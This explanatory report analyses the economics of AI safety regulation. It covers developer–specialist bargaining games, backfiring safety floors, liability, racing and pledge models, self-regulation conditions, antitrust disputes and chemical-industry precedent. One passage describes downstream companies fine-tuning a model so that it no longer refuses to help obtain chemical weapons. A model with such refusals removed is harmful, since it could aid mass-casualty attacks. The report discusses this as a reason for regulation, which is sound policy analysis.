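It would be natural to conclude that the chatbots are less safe because the developer stops at 6.25. While the agencies are still adding their own examples, that conclusion is wrong. Suppose their target is 8:

| | Developer stops at 6.25 | Developer continues to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's contribution to each chatbot | 2.5 | 5 |
| Each agency's addition | 5.5 | 3 |
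| Final safety | 8 | 8 |
| Developer's cost | 5.25 | 24 |
| Ten agencies' cost | 55 | 30 |
| Total cost | 60.25 | 54 |

The agencies make up the difference, so customers get equally safe chatbots in both cases. But this wastes effort, because ten agencies each do work that the developer could have done once. Level 25 is ideal for the industry only while the agencies' target exceeds 5, the developer's contribution at that level. If the target were lower, the agencies would stop adding examples before the developer reached 25, and further work by the developer wouldn't reduce duplication.

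The developer's spending determines final safety only once the agencies have stopped investing. If the agencies' target is 2 and β is 1, the developer trains to about 4.6, which gives every chatbot a safety level of about 2.15, and the agencies add nothing. A developer that captured the whole benefit would bring the level to about 2.71, so the developer's weak bargaining position does make the chatbots less safe in this case. But even 2.15 is slightly above the level that would maximise the industry's profit, because competition between agencies for customers adds to the pressure for safety. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the developer may underinvest.

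This affects what a safety rule can achieve. With the agencies' target at 8, a floor of 25 on the developer would save money without making any chatbot safer. A regulator that set a floor only for the developer would have to require a level above 64 to raise final safety. A floor on the finished chatbot works more directly. With that floor at 10, each agency would add 7.5 examples instead of 5.5, and the developer would stay at 6.25.

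The effects of fines and subsidies also depend on who receives them. Larger fines for accidents raise the agencies' target, as do subsidies for their safety work. A subsidy to the developer only shifts work from the agencies to the developer as long as the agencies are still investing. Subsidies cost the government money, while strict floors and fines reduce profits and may lead agencies to give up the model or the developer to leave the market.

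### One developer and one specialist

A safety floor never lowers safety in Tsoy's game. Laufer and colleagues get a different result from a game in which the developer and a specialist share the revenue from one product. The full game covers safety and performance, though its simplest version covers only safety.

The developer brings its model to safety level g. The specialist then brings the finished product to level s, which cannot be lower than g. The developer's work costs c₀g² and the specialist's costs c₁(s − g)², so each further improvement costs more than the one before. The product earns revenue of r × s, which means that buyers pay more for a safer product. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue, and the specialist receives the rest. Their profits are:

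- Developer: δrs − c₀g²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

A regulator can set a minimum safety level θ_G for the developer's model, a minimum θ_D for the finished product, or both. Either company can refuse the deal, and then both earn nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The specialist, which moves last, gets half of any extra revenue but pays the whole cost of its own work, so it adds 0.25 to safety whatever level it starts from. The developer also stops at 0.25, for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

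Suppose a regulator then requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it starts from nothing, so the developer does no safety work and earns 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work at a cost of 0.2401 and keeps 0.0049, barely enough to stay in business. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

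A drop of 0.01 is small, but the same formulas give larger ones:

| Rule | Developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
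| Developer's model must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.4 on the product cuts safety by a fifth. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue by relying on it than it would save. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety, because it requires at least as much as the companies would have provided without it.

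A strict safety floor on the specialist alone can raise safety as far as floors on both companies can, but it divides the work and profit differently. If only the final product must reach a safety level of 1, the developer does just enough of the work to keep the specialist in the deal, and the specialist earns nothing. If the developer's model must also reach 0.5, the two companies share the work and the profit equally.

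The floor still backfires even if the companies can renegotiate the split. When Laufer and colleagues let them choose the split that maximises their joint profit after they learn of the 0.49 floor, the developer's share rises to about 88 percent and the developer does half the safety work. That removes most of the waste, but final safety is still 0.49.

A weak floor on the specialist can backfire with other numbers too. In the safety-only game, for every split that leaves both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove a similar result for the game with performance and safety, provided that costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both without a rule. Floors on both companies can also backfire if the specialist's is weak and the developer's is much lower. A floor on the developer alone does not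 backfire.

### Why a promise is not enough

Both companies earn more under floors of 0.5 and 1 than without rules. They could try to get the same result by agreeing to do 0.5 of safety work each.

Suppose the developer keeps its promise and delivers a model at 0.5. If the specialist also keeps its promise, it earns 0.25. If it adds only 0.25, it earns 0.3125, so it has a reason to break its promise. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. The developer foresees this, so it does only 0.25 of work from the start. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each company's pursuit of its own profit leaves both worse off than if both had kept their promises.

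A legal floor works as a commitment device here because it removes the option to stop early. Laufer and colleagues point out that both companies would pay for the floor if it cost less than they gained from it, which is 0.0625 each in the example. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

Both companies might want some regulation, but they may not want the same regulation. The developer would earn 0.41 under a strict floor on the specialist alone, compared with 0.25 when both are bound. The specialist would earn 0.3125 under a floor of 0.5 on the developer alone. Each company therefore has a reason to lobby for a rule that binds only the other. A developer's call to regulate AI "uses" or "applications" is as consistent with this incentive as with a wish for mutual commitment.

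The developer could also commit the specialist to a minimum safety level without regulation, by writing it into the licence with a penalty for missing it. The companies in the game can't do this because they can agree only on how to split revenue. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that legal floors work like a richer kind of contract and that other contracts might give different results. Someone would have to be able to measure safety in either case, whether a court or auditor for a private contract or an inspector for a legal floor.

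### Why the two games disagree about weak rules

According to Tsoy, the difference arises because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and leave out both competition between specialists and direct bargaining over fees.

Without a rule, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' game adds 0.25 to the safety level of whatever model it receives. If the developer cuts its safety work by 0.1, the finished product is 0.1 less safe and brings in less revenue. The developer bears part of that loss, which gives it a reason to do the work. A safety floor of 0.49 weakens that reason, because the specialist must then make up for the developer's cut.

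In Tsoy's game, the agencies already make up any shortfall in safety until they reach their target, so a floor below that target changes nothing. A floor above it makes the agencies do more, but the developer can still earn higher fees by saving them work, because it negotiates the fee after training the model. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree on the split before either invests, so a developer that leaves the work to the specialist keeps its full share.

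Which game is more realistic depends on the contract. Laufer and colleagues' game better fits a developer that agrees to a fixed share of a partner's revenue before it builds its next model. Tsoy's better fits a developer that sets a new price for each model, although a small specialist that pays the listed price does not bargain at all.

In both games, imposing a floor on the specialist alone does no good if the specialist already meets it. It has no effect in Tsoy's game and may do harm in Laufer and colleagues'. But real specialists are not identical, as the firms in Tsoy's game are, so a floor that most of them already meet can still force the most careless to improve. In Laufer and colleagues' example of three specialists in different fields, floors on the developer and the specialists together improved the least safe product without making the others worse than they would have been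 with no rules.

### Harm to outsiders, catastrophes and enforcement

Both games assume companies benefit financially from safety, either because buyers value it or because accidents are costly to the seller. Externalities weaken that assumption. Suppose revenue in Laufer and colleagues' game rises only a fifth as fast with safety, so that r is 0.2. Unregulated safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the most each company can gain from a pair of equally shared floors falls from 0.0625 to 0.0025. The companies have little reason to ask for regulation, even though outsiders may need it more.

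Neither game describes a catastrophe. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. The calculations also assume that avoidable accident costs are small compared with the value of the business. A biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help would violate both assumptions. Laufer and colleagues use a single number for all kinds of risk, so their game cannot distinguish a product that often makes small mistakes from one that might make a disastrous one.

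Both papers also assume that companies obey the rules because penalties are certain or large enough. In the example with floors of 0.5 and 1, the specialist could gain 0.0625 by stopping at 0.75. If inspectors caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed 0.625 to deter this. The specialist would receive only 0.375 in revenue from the product, so even a strict floor may have little effect on a specialist that cannot pay the fine.

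### Moving liability along the chain

In Tsoy's main game, the agencies are liable for accidents and the developer is not. An appendix covers two changes to this rule. If the law moves part of the agencies' liability to the developer, safety and profits stay the same because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. If the law instead adds new liability, safety work increases when training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the added cost may shrink the business so much that the companies spend less on safety.

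The first result is a reason not to assume that the company the law charges is the one that finally pays. But it holds only when companies can bargain freely and pay what they owe.

In medicine, liability can also fall on the person who uses the product. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies a firm that designs a diagnostic tool and a physician who decides whether to consult it. The tool is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients because improving it for them costs more. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation for one of these patients is liable. The paper bases this liability on a 2024 US rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms and leaves out ordinary malpractice claims.

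A little liability makes the physician consult the tool less often for the patients the rule is meant to protect. As liability rises further, the firm spends more on accuracy for those patients or makes the tool equally accurate for everyone, and the physician uses it more again. This resembles backfiring, since a weak rule on the downstream party can hurt the people it should help. But the harm here comes from reduced use, while in Laufer and colleagues' game it comes from a developer doing less.

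Directly requiring equal accuracy across groups can fail too. Luan and colleagues find that the firm may comply mostly by making the tool less accurate for the advantaged group, while improving it only modestly for the other. If physicians are also paid for using AI, the requirement can leave both groups worse off.

### Rival developers and shared knowledge

Tsoy's main game has only one developer. In an extension with several, an agency can threaten to switch developers, which lowers the fees but does not change the level of safety work. This result holds only if switching is difficult enough that developers still make a profit. The extension does not cover a race in which developers cut safety work to release a model first.

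The finding that competing agencies overspend on safety also depends on the assumption that an agency's work helps nobody else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite about companies that deploy AI agents and check the agents' work. One company's checking creates precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use. If each company also bears only part of the harm to society when its agents fail, all of them check too little.

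The two conclusions are compatible because they apply to different kinds of work. Examples that teach a chatbot one agency's cancellation terms are of little use to its rivals, and competition may give the agency ample reason to pay for them. A test that reveals a new way to defraud customers could protect the whole industry, but the agency that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.

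### Specialists that make a model less safe

In both games the specialist can only add to the developer's safety work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes specialists and others who weaken that work. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse to help people obtain chemical weapons, and a company that trains the model further might override the refusal. The company may do this deliberately, or it may accidentally make the model more dangerous while improving it for a legitimate purpose. Laufer and colleagues also note that further training can reduce safety, especially when the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available.

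The case for regulating the developer alone is weaker if a specialist can undo the developer's safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the developer guarantees that the finished product reaches at least 0.5, but that guarantee no longer holds if the specialist can lower the level.

Regulating every company that modifies a model is difficult because these companies are numerous, spread across the world and often small, and they may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they have created. The developer knows more about the model but cannot predict every modification. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both developers and the companies that modify their models. When governments do regulate developers, the rules should, in their view, require developers to reduce the risks of modification,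 for example by restricting what customers can change. They would extend binding rules to the companies that modify models only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

That rule is narrower than the pair of floors that works best in Laufer and colleagues' game. It would spare most specialists the cost of compliance, but a developer responsible for its customers' changes might forbid useful changes as well as dangerous ones.

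## Under what conditions will competitors regulate themselves?

In Laufer and colleagues' game, a developer and a specialist would both gain from promising more safety work, but the specialist would then gain by breaking its promise. Competitors have a similar problem. A frontier developer that tests its models for an extra month loses a month to its rivals unless they do the same.

Some industries do agree on rules, and writers on self-regulation list seven conditions that make this more likely: a credible threat of law, a shared reputation, a small number of similar companies, conduct that others can see, repeated dealings, the power to punish cheats, and legal freedom to make an agreement. An industry may not need all seven. For example, a large enough fine can deter cheating by a company that has no interest in future cooperation.

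### A credible threat of law

Companies often adopt a code to avoid something they expect to be worse, such as legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled polluters who join a voluntary agreement because legislators may otherwise act. Such an agreement gives companies more choice in how they reduce pollution and may be cheaper for the government to run.

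Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a law that would cost each of ten companies $10 million. Each company's expected cost is then $6 million. If all ten adopt a code that costs $3 million each, the chance of the law falls to 10 percent. The expected cost falls to $4 million, made up of $3 million for the code and $1 million for the remaining risk of a law.

A company can do better still by leaving the code while the other nine follow it. Suppose each departure raises the chance of the law by 5 percentage points. The first company to leave saves $3 million and adds only $0.5 million to its own expected cost from the law. Its departure costs the other nine $4.5 million in total, but it has no financial reason to care about that.

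| Companies following the code | Chance of the law | Expected cost to a member | Expected cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $4 million | – |
| 9 | 15% | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 5 | 35% | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 0 | 60% | – | $6 million |

When only five members remain, each expects to pay more than if the code had never existed. If they leave too, every company again expects to pay $6 million.

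A company would stay voluntarily only if leaving raised the chance of the law by more than 30 percentage points. This might be true of a market leader, because legislators would notice its departure. To keep the other companies, an industry body would need a penalty of more than $2.5 million for leaving, and it could not impose one on a company that had never joined.

Free-riding does not always destroy an agreement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) points out that most earlier models, including Segerson and Miceli's, cover a single company, which has nobody to free-ride on. Its example has two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the companies miss that target. Under the tax, each company would emit 8 units and keep $64.

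If the companies share the reduction voluntarily, each emits 8 units and earns $96. If one company makes the whole reduction, it emits 6 units and earns $84, while the other earns $100. A company whose rival refuses to help makes the reduction alone, because it would earn only $64 under the tax. The industry then meets its target, but at a higher total cost than if the companies had shared the reduction. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12 instead of 16, a company acting alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so both companies may do nothing.

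The two examples differ in how much one company's decision matters. Among the ten companies, each departure adds a little to the risk of a law. In Dawson and Segerson's example, the tax is certain if the last cooperating company gives up. Legislators therefore make free-riding less attractive if they say in advance what result they want and what they will do if they don't get it.

Somebody also has to campaign for the law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models companies that first choose how much pollution to prevent and a public that then decides whether to pay for a campaign for stricter rules. Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to the public and the campaign would cost $4 million. The public would gain $6 million by campaigning, so a code worth slightly more than that to the public is enough to prevent the campaign. If the campaign would cost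 more than $10 million, it wouldn't be worth paying for, and companies would need no code to prevent it.

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that, under certain assumptions, the public is better off with such a code than with a political fight, because the code avoids the cost of campaigning. They also find that American states with more conservation-group members per head had lower toxic releases relative to industrial output, which fits the theory. But the people in their model know that pollution harms them. The future victims of a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help don't know who they are, so they cannot organise, and developers can expect less pressure on their behalf.

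### A shared reputation

Companies may also regulate themselves because they suffer for one another's mistakes. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares an industry's reputation to a fishery that every boat can damage. If customers, insurers and regulators can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they punish all of them. News of contaminated spinach, for instance, hurt sales of other companies' salads. Barnett and King found that accidents at one American chemical company reduced the share prices of others, and more so after the Bhopal disaster of 1984.

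Anthropic has warned investors about the same danger from incidents at other frontier developers. This danger gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to be careful itself, because its rivals may bear most of the damage from its own accident.

A company that wants to protect the industry's reputation also has cheaper options than preventing accidents. Barnett and King note that an industry body can lobby regulators, advertise, and reassure the public quickly after an accident. Some of this is useful, since neighbours of a chemical plant need to know what has leaked. But an industry could repair its reputation this way without becoming safer.

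Careful companies might prefer to separate their reputations from everyone else's. Barnett and King explain that membership of a self-regulation scheme can signal quality if joining is too burdensome for careless companies but manageable for careful ones. The scheme also needs a credible check, usually by an outside auditor, and the public must be able to reward members, for example by buying from them. A hospital could choose X-ray tools certified by such a scheme. But someone worried about a chatbot-assisted attack gains no protection by switching chatbots, because the attacker can still use the unsafe one.

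When certification succeeds, buyers can tell careful companies from careless ones. The careful companies then suffer less from careless companies' accidents, so they have less reason to police those companies.

Self-interested companies sometimes stay in a scheme that also benefits outsiders. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data on chemical companies and found signs that they took part to sustain a generally useful institution rather than for members-only benefits.

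### Repeated dealings

Two developers that expect to compete for years have more reason to cooperate than two that will meet once. Suppose each decides, before every new model, whether to test it fully or skip some tests. A developer's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer skips** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each developer does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested.

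Now suppose the game continues, and each developer tests as long as the other does but skips for ever once the other has skipped. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. If w is 0.5, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 1.5 today. Testing for ever is worth 3/(1 − w). Skipping now is worth 5 today plus 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Testing is at least as good when:

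w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At a weight of exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. The weight is lower if a company is impatient or thinks there may be no next round, so a start-up about to run out of money is unlikely to cooperate.

If a race gives a developer that skips testing alone a dominant position worth 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or about 0.89. A weight of 0.8 is then too low, because continued testing is worth 15 and skipping is worth 24. The prize may also reduce the weight, because a developer that expects the winner to take the whole market has little reason to value later rounds.

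Askell and colleagues similarly argue that if sudden progress on one system could put its developer years ahead, the race would be more like a single game than a repeated one. They also warn that not every race has a finishing line and that being first is not always best. A company that follows can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If second place is nearly as good as first, the prize of 20 is far too high.

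### Visible conduct

Retaliation also depends on finding out that a rival has cheated. If finding out takes two rounds, the skipper collects 5 twice before the other developer responds. With the original payoffs, the threshold then rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Rivals can see when a developer releases a model, but they can't easily see how many tests it ran or what it did about the results. Askell and colleagues add that an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it, and that a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and give members a forum for changing the rules. An auditor with access to a developer's test records could check both the tests and the developer's response to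 them without passing trade secrets to rivals.

Mistakes do more harm if the punishment is never to cooperate again. If a developer wrongly suspects its rival of skipping tests, it will start skipping them too, the rival will respond in kind, and both will end up with a payoff of 1. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness.

Safety agreements also differ from the price-fixing agreements that economists often study with this kind of game. Members of a cartel punish a cheat by cutting prices, which benefits customers, but developers punish a cheat by doing less testing themselves, which puts more people at risk.

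### Changing the payoffs

Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, and most of them correspond to a number in the table above:

- high trust, or confidence that the rival will cooperate
- shared upside, a larger gain when both cooperate (the 3)
- low exposure, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 0)
- low advantage, a smaller gain for a company that cheats alone (the 5)
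- shared downside, a worse result when both cheat (the 1)

With the original payoffs and a single round, no amount of trust is enough, because a developer that is certain its rival will test still gains by skipping. If lawsuits reduce the lone skipper's payoff from 5 to 2, a developer does better to test when its rival does. It should then test if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to test. If careless behaviour by both would also bring costly regulation, reducing the payoff when both skip from 1 to 0.5, a chance above 33 percent is enough.

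Trust and incentives strengthen each other, since a company with more to gain from cooperating is easier to trust. Askell and colleagues recommend that developers work together on common safety problems and open more of their work to oversight. They also suggest correcting mistaken beliefs, because a company that overestimates how much its interests conflict with its rivals' may give up on an agreement that would have worked.

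The example also shows why self-regulation may depend on outside pressure. Drug companies have much to gain from reaching the market first, but Askell and colleagues observe that they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. The researchers think this is most likely because regulation, liability, industry rules and the market already make drug companies pay more of the cost of failures.

### Few and similar companies

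A small group can watch its members more easily, and each member's conduct affects the result more. If the code in the threat-of-law example had only two members and each departure raised the chance of a law by 25 percentage points, leaving would save a member $3 million and cost it $2.5 million. A member would still gain by leaving, but much less than with ten members.

Maxwell and colleagues nonetheless find that the number of companies has an ambiguous effect on self-regulation. Having more companies increases free-riding, but it also changes how hard each side lobbies, and so how strict a law the industry can expect. They cite a 1995 study by Arora and Cason that found voluntary pollution control was more common in industries with many competitors than in concentrated ones.

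Companies with similar products and costs can more easily accept the same rule. But Askell and colleagues argue that a race between close rivals is harder to restrain than one with a clear leader, because saving a little time can change who wins. A developer two years ahead could spend a month on tests and keep its lead. There are few frontier developers, which makes self-regulation easier, but none has a large lead.

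### A race that can end in disaster

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds the risk that carelessness destroys what the companies are racing for, which the games so far leave out. Two developers race for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely throughout. Working safely costs extra money, and working unsafely is s times as fast. If a developer wins by working unsafely, there is a chance p that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

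Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is worth 100 per round of safe work. Leaving out small costs and the income earned along the way, the average payoffs per round are:

| Chance of disaster | Each developer, both safe | Each developer, both unsafe | Unsafe developer with a safe rival | Safe developer with an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | 0 |
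| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

When unsafe work carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, both developers do better by working unsafely, even after accounting for that risk. At 50 percent, both would prefer that they both work safely, but each gains by working unsafely whatever the other does. At 90 percent, unsafe work is so likely to fail that developers usually work safely without any agreement.

Private and collective interest conflict when:

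1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, that is between about 33 and 78 percent. At the lower limit, two unsafe developers earn the same as two safe ones. Above the upper limit, safe work earns more than unsafe work against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe work then tends to spread, because developers in the model copy others who earn more.

The conflict is milder near the upper limit. When the risk is above about 67 percent, a developer that knows its rival will be safe earns more by being safe too. At 70 percent, for example, it earns 50 by staying safe and 45 by cheating. A developer that doesn't know this may still cheat, because it gets nothing if it stays safe and its rival doesn't. A believable promise could therefore be enough between 67 and 78 percent. At lower risks, the developers also need some penalty for cheating.

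### Pledges with penalties

Han and colleagues then let the two developers pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that refuses can work unsafely without punishment. A developer that pledges and then works unsafely faces a penalty that slows it down. In the main example, the penalty reduces the developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer.

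Either the other developer or an outside institution imposes the penalty. A developer that punishes its rival also slows itself down, by 0.3 in the low case and 1 in the high case.

When the risk of disaster was low, developers that refused to pledge and took risks became the most common. In the lower part of the conflict zone, the most successful developers pledged, kept their word and punished those who didn't. At higher risks, developers that worked safely without a pledge prevailed. If punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. An outside institution achieved similar results, but a penalty half as large did less to prevent unsafe work in the conflict zone.

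The alternative in the model is to punish all unsafe work, whether or not the developer has promised to avoid it. When this punishment was effective and took few resources, it also deterred risk-taking when the risk was low and both developers would have gained from it. Pledges avoid this problem without requiring a regulator to know the true risk. This is a serious argument for voluntary commitments, because nobody can estimate the risk well early in a technology's life.

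A developer in the conflict zone does worse by refusing to pledge, because developers that are willing to pledge work unsafely when their rival refuses. At a disaster risk of 50 percent, a refuser earns 37.5, while two developers that keep their pledges earn about 50 each. In the threat-of-law example, by contrast, the nine remaining members kept following the code and the tenth benefited from their restraint. To work as the pledges do, a real code would need a similar condition, such as a clause that releases members if a major competitor stays out. This would discourage free-riding, but if a competitor refused to join anyway, everyone would become less careful.

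### When outsiders bear the disaster

Han and colleagues count only the developers' payoffs. In their model, a disaster wipes out the developers' gains but harms nobody else, which is why taking a 20 percent risk can count as a good result.

Suppose instead that a disaster also costs outsiders h times the value of the prize. Safe work is then better for society whenever the risk exceeds:

(1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)

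If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and outsiders lose ten times the prize, the limit falls from 33 percent to about 3 percent. The developers' incentives haven't changed, so they still tend to work unsafely at any risk up to 78 percent. The conflict now covers risks from about 3 to 78 percent, almost the whole range in which developers tend to work unsafely.

Pledges do not protect outsiders when developers earn more from unsafe work. At a 10 percent risk, two unsafe developers earn 135 per round between them and two safe ones earn 100. Outsiders' expected loss from the unsafe work is 150 on the same scale. By pledging to work safely, the developers would give up 35 between them to protect other people. They have no reason to do this, so penalties for breaking pledges have no effect.

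If developers also had to pay for outsiders' losses, they would tend to choose safe work at any risk above about 7 percent. That would nearly remove the conflict, but a developer cannot pay ten times the value of everything it hoped to win. In this model, the case for voluntary pledges is therefore strongest when the developers themselves would suffer most of the harm. That is much more true of a product that embarrasses its developer than of one that helps someone build a weapon.

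### Antitrust law

A code is an agreement between competitors, and antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making agreements that harm their customers. Askell and colleagues point out that developers can cooperate on safety while still competing in research. Customers lose little if developers share a test for dangerous behaviour, but an agreement to release new models more slowly makes customers wait for better products and so carries more legal risk.

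Competitors who agree to limit competition for safety reasons can still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, and that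 this makes paid subscriptions less valuable.

The subscribers object to the companies slowing down together, but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. An agreement would solve this problem, which also arises in the repeated game, where a developer that tests alone gets nothing.

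To win, the subscribers must show that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement. Even if they lose, the suit has made it riskier for one executive to answer another's proposal in public.

Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

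Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing law already offers several routes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such work fits within existing antitrust law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. Regulators may provide that guidance, since the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors when the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the agencies should address.

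Some critics question AI companies' motives for requesting an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, though it also proposes a structure for safety talks. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

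The strength of that criticism depends on what the companies are asking for. Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, while Amodei asked in his essay for a narrow waiver for conversations. A broad exemption could let the leading companies protect their profits as well as the public, but they would have much less opportunity to protect profits under a waiver for sharing test results.

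Maxwell and colleagues favour allowing an industry to agree on voluntary pollution control. In their model, coordination prevents free-riding, so companies can sometimes avert regulation that they could not avert separately. Because the companies in the model still compete for sales, the argument applies more clearly to a shared safety standard than to an agreed delay.

Barnett and King note that antitrust law in many industries forbids a central body from controlling and punishing its members. A group of AI developers might therefore be allowed to make a promise but not to punish members who break it. Han and colleagues' results, however, depend on effective penalties. Supervised self-regulation, as in US stockbroking, is one way around this restriction.

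### How AI developers compare

General-purpose developers have a strong shared reputation but are in a race that makes promises hard to keep. Specialists vary much more. Many already face sector regulators, and they usually compete for smaller prizes, but they are too numerous and work in too many fields for a single code to suit them all. A code for makers of X-ray software, for example, is more plausible than one for every company that has adapted a chatbot.

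| Condition | General-purpose developers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Credible threat of law | Uncertain. States are suing OpenAI, but President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September 2026. | Strong in regulated fields such as medicine, where much of the law already exists. Weaker for products such as travel chatbots. |
| Shared reputation | Strong. One developer's accident could bring regulation on all of them. | Moderate, and mostly within one field. A faulty X-ray tool does little harm to the reputation of legal software. |
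| Few and similar companies | Mixed. There are few at the frontier, but they are close rivals in a race. | Weak overall, because they are numerous and varied. Stronger in fields with a few large suppliers, such as legal research. |
| Visible conduct | Weak. Rivals can see releases but not most testing. | Moderate. Buyers can test a product against its intended purpose, though they may need expert help to measure its error rate. |
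| Repeated dealings | Mixed. Developers release models regularly, but a large prize for being first reduces the value of future cooperation. | Moderate to strong for established companies. Weak for start-ups that may soon run out of money. |
| Power to punish | Weak. Retaliating by doing less testing endangers the public, and antitrust law may limit joint penalties. | Moderate. Buyers can demand certification, and a general-purpose developer can withdraw access to its model. |
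| Legal freedom to agree | Disputed for a joint slowdown, greater for shared tests and standards. | Greater for technical standards, but the same antitrust law applies to agreements that restrict sales or delay products. |

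## How well has self-regulation worked in other industries?

American chemical, nuclear and electricity companies have all written their own safety rules, in each case after an accident or blackout that alarmed the public. The chemical industry offers the best evidence on whether such rules reduce harm, because researchers can compare companies that joined its scheme with those that did not. Almost every nuclear and electricity company took part in its industry's scheme, so there are few or no non-members for comparison.

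### Chemicals: Responsible Care

The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main association adopted Responsible Care, a code that every member had to accept.

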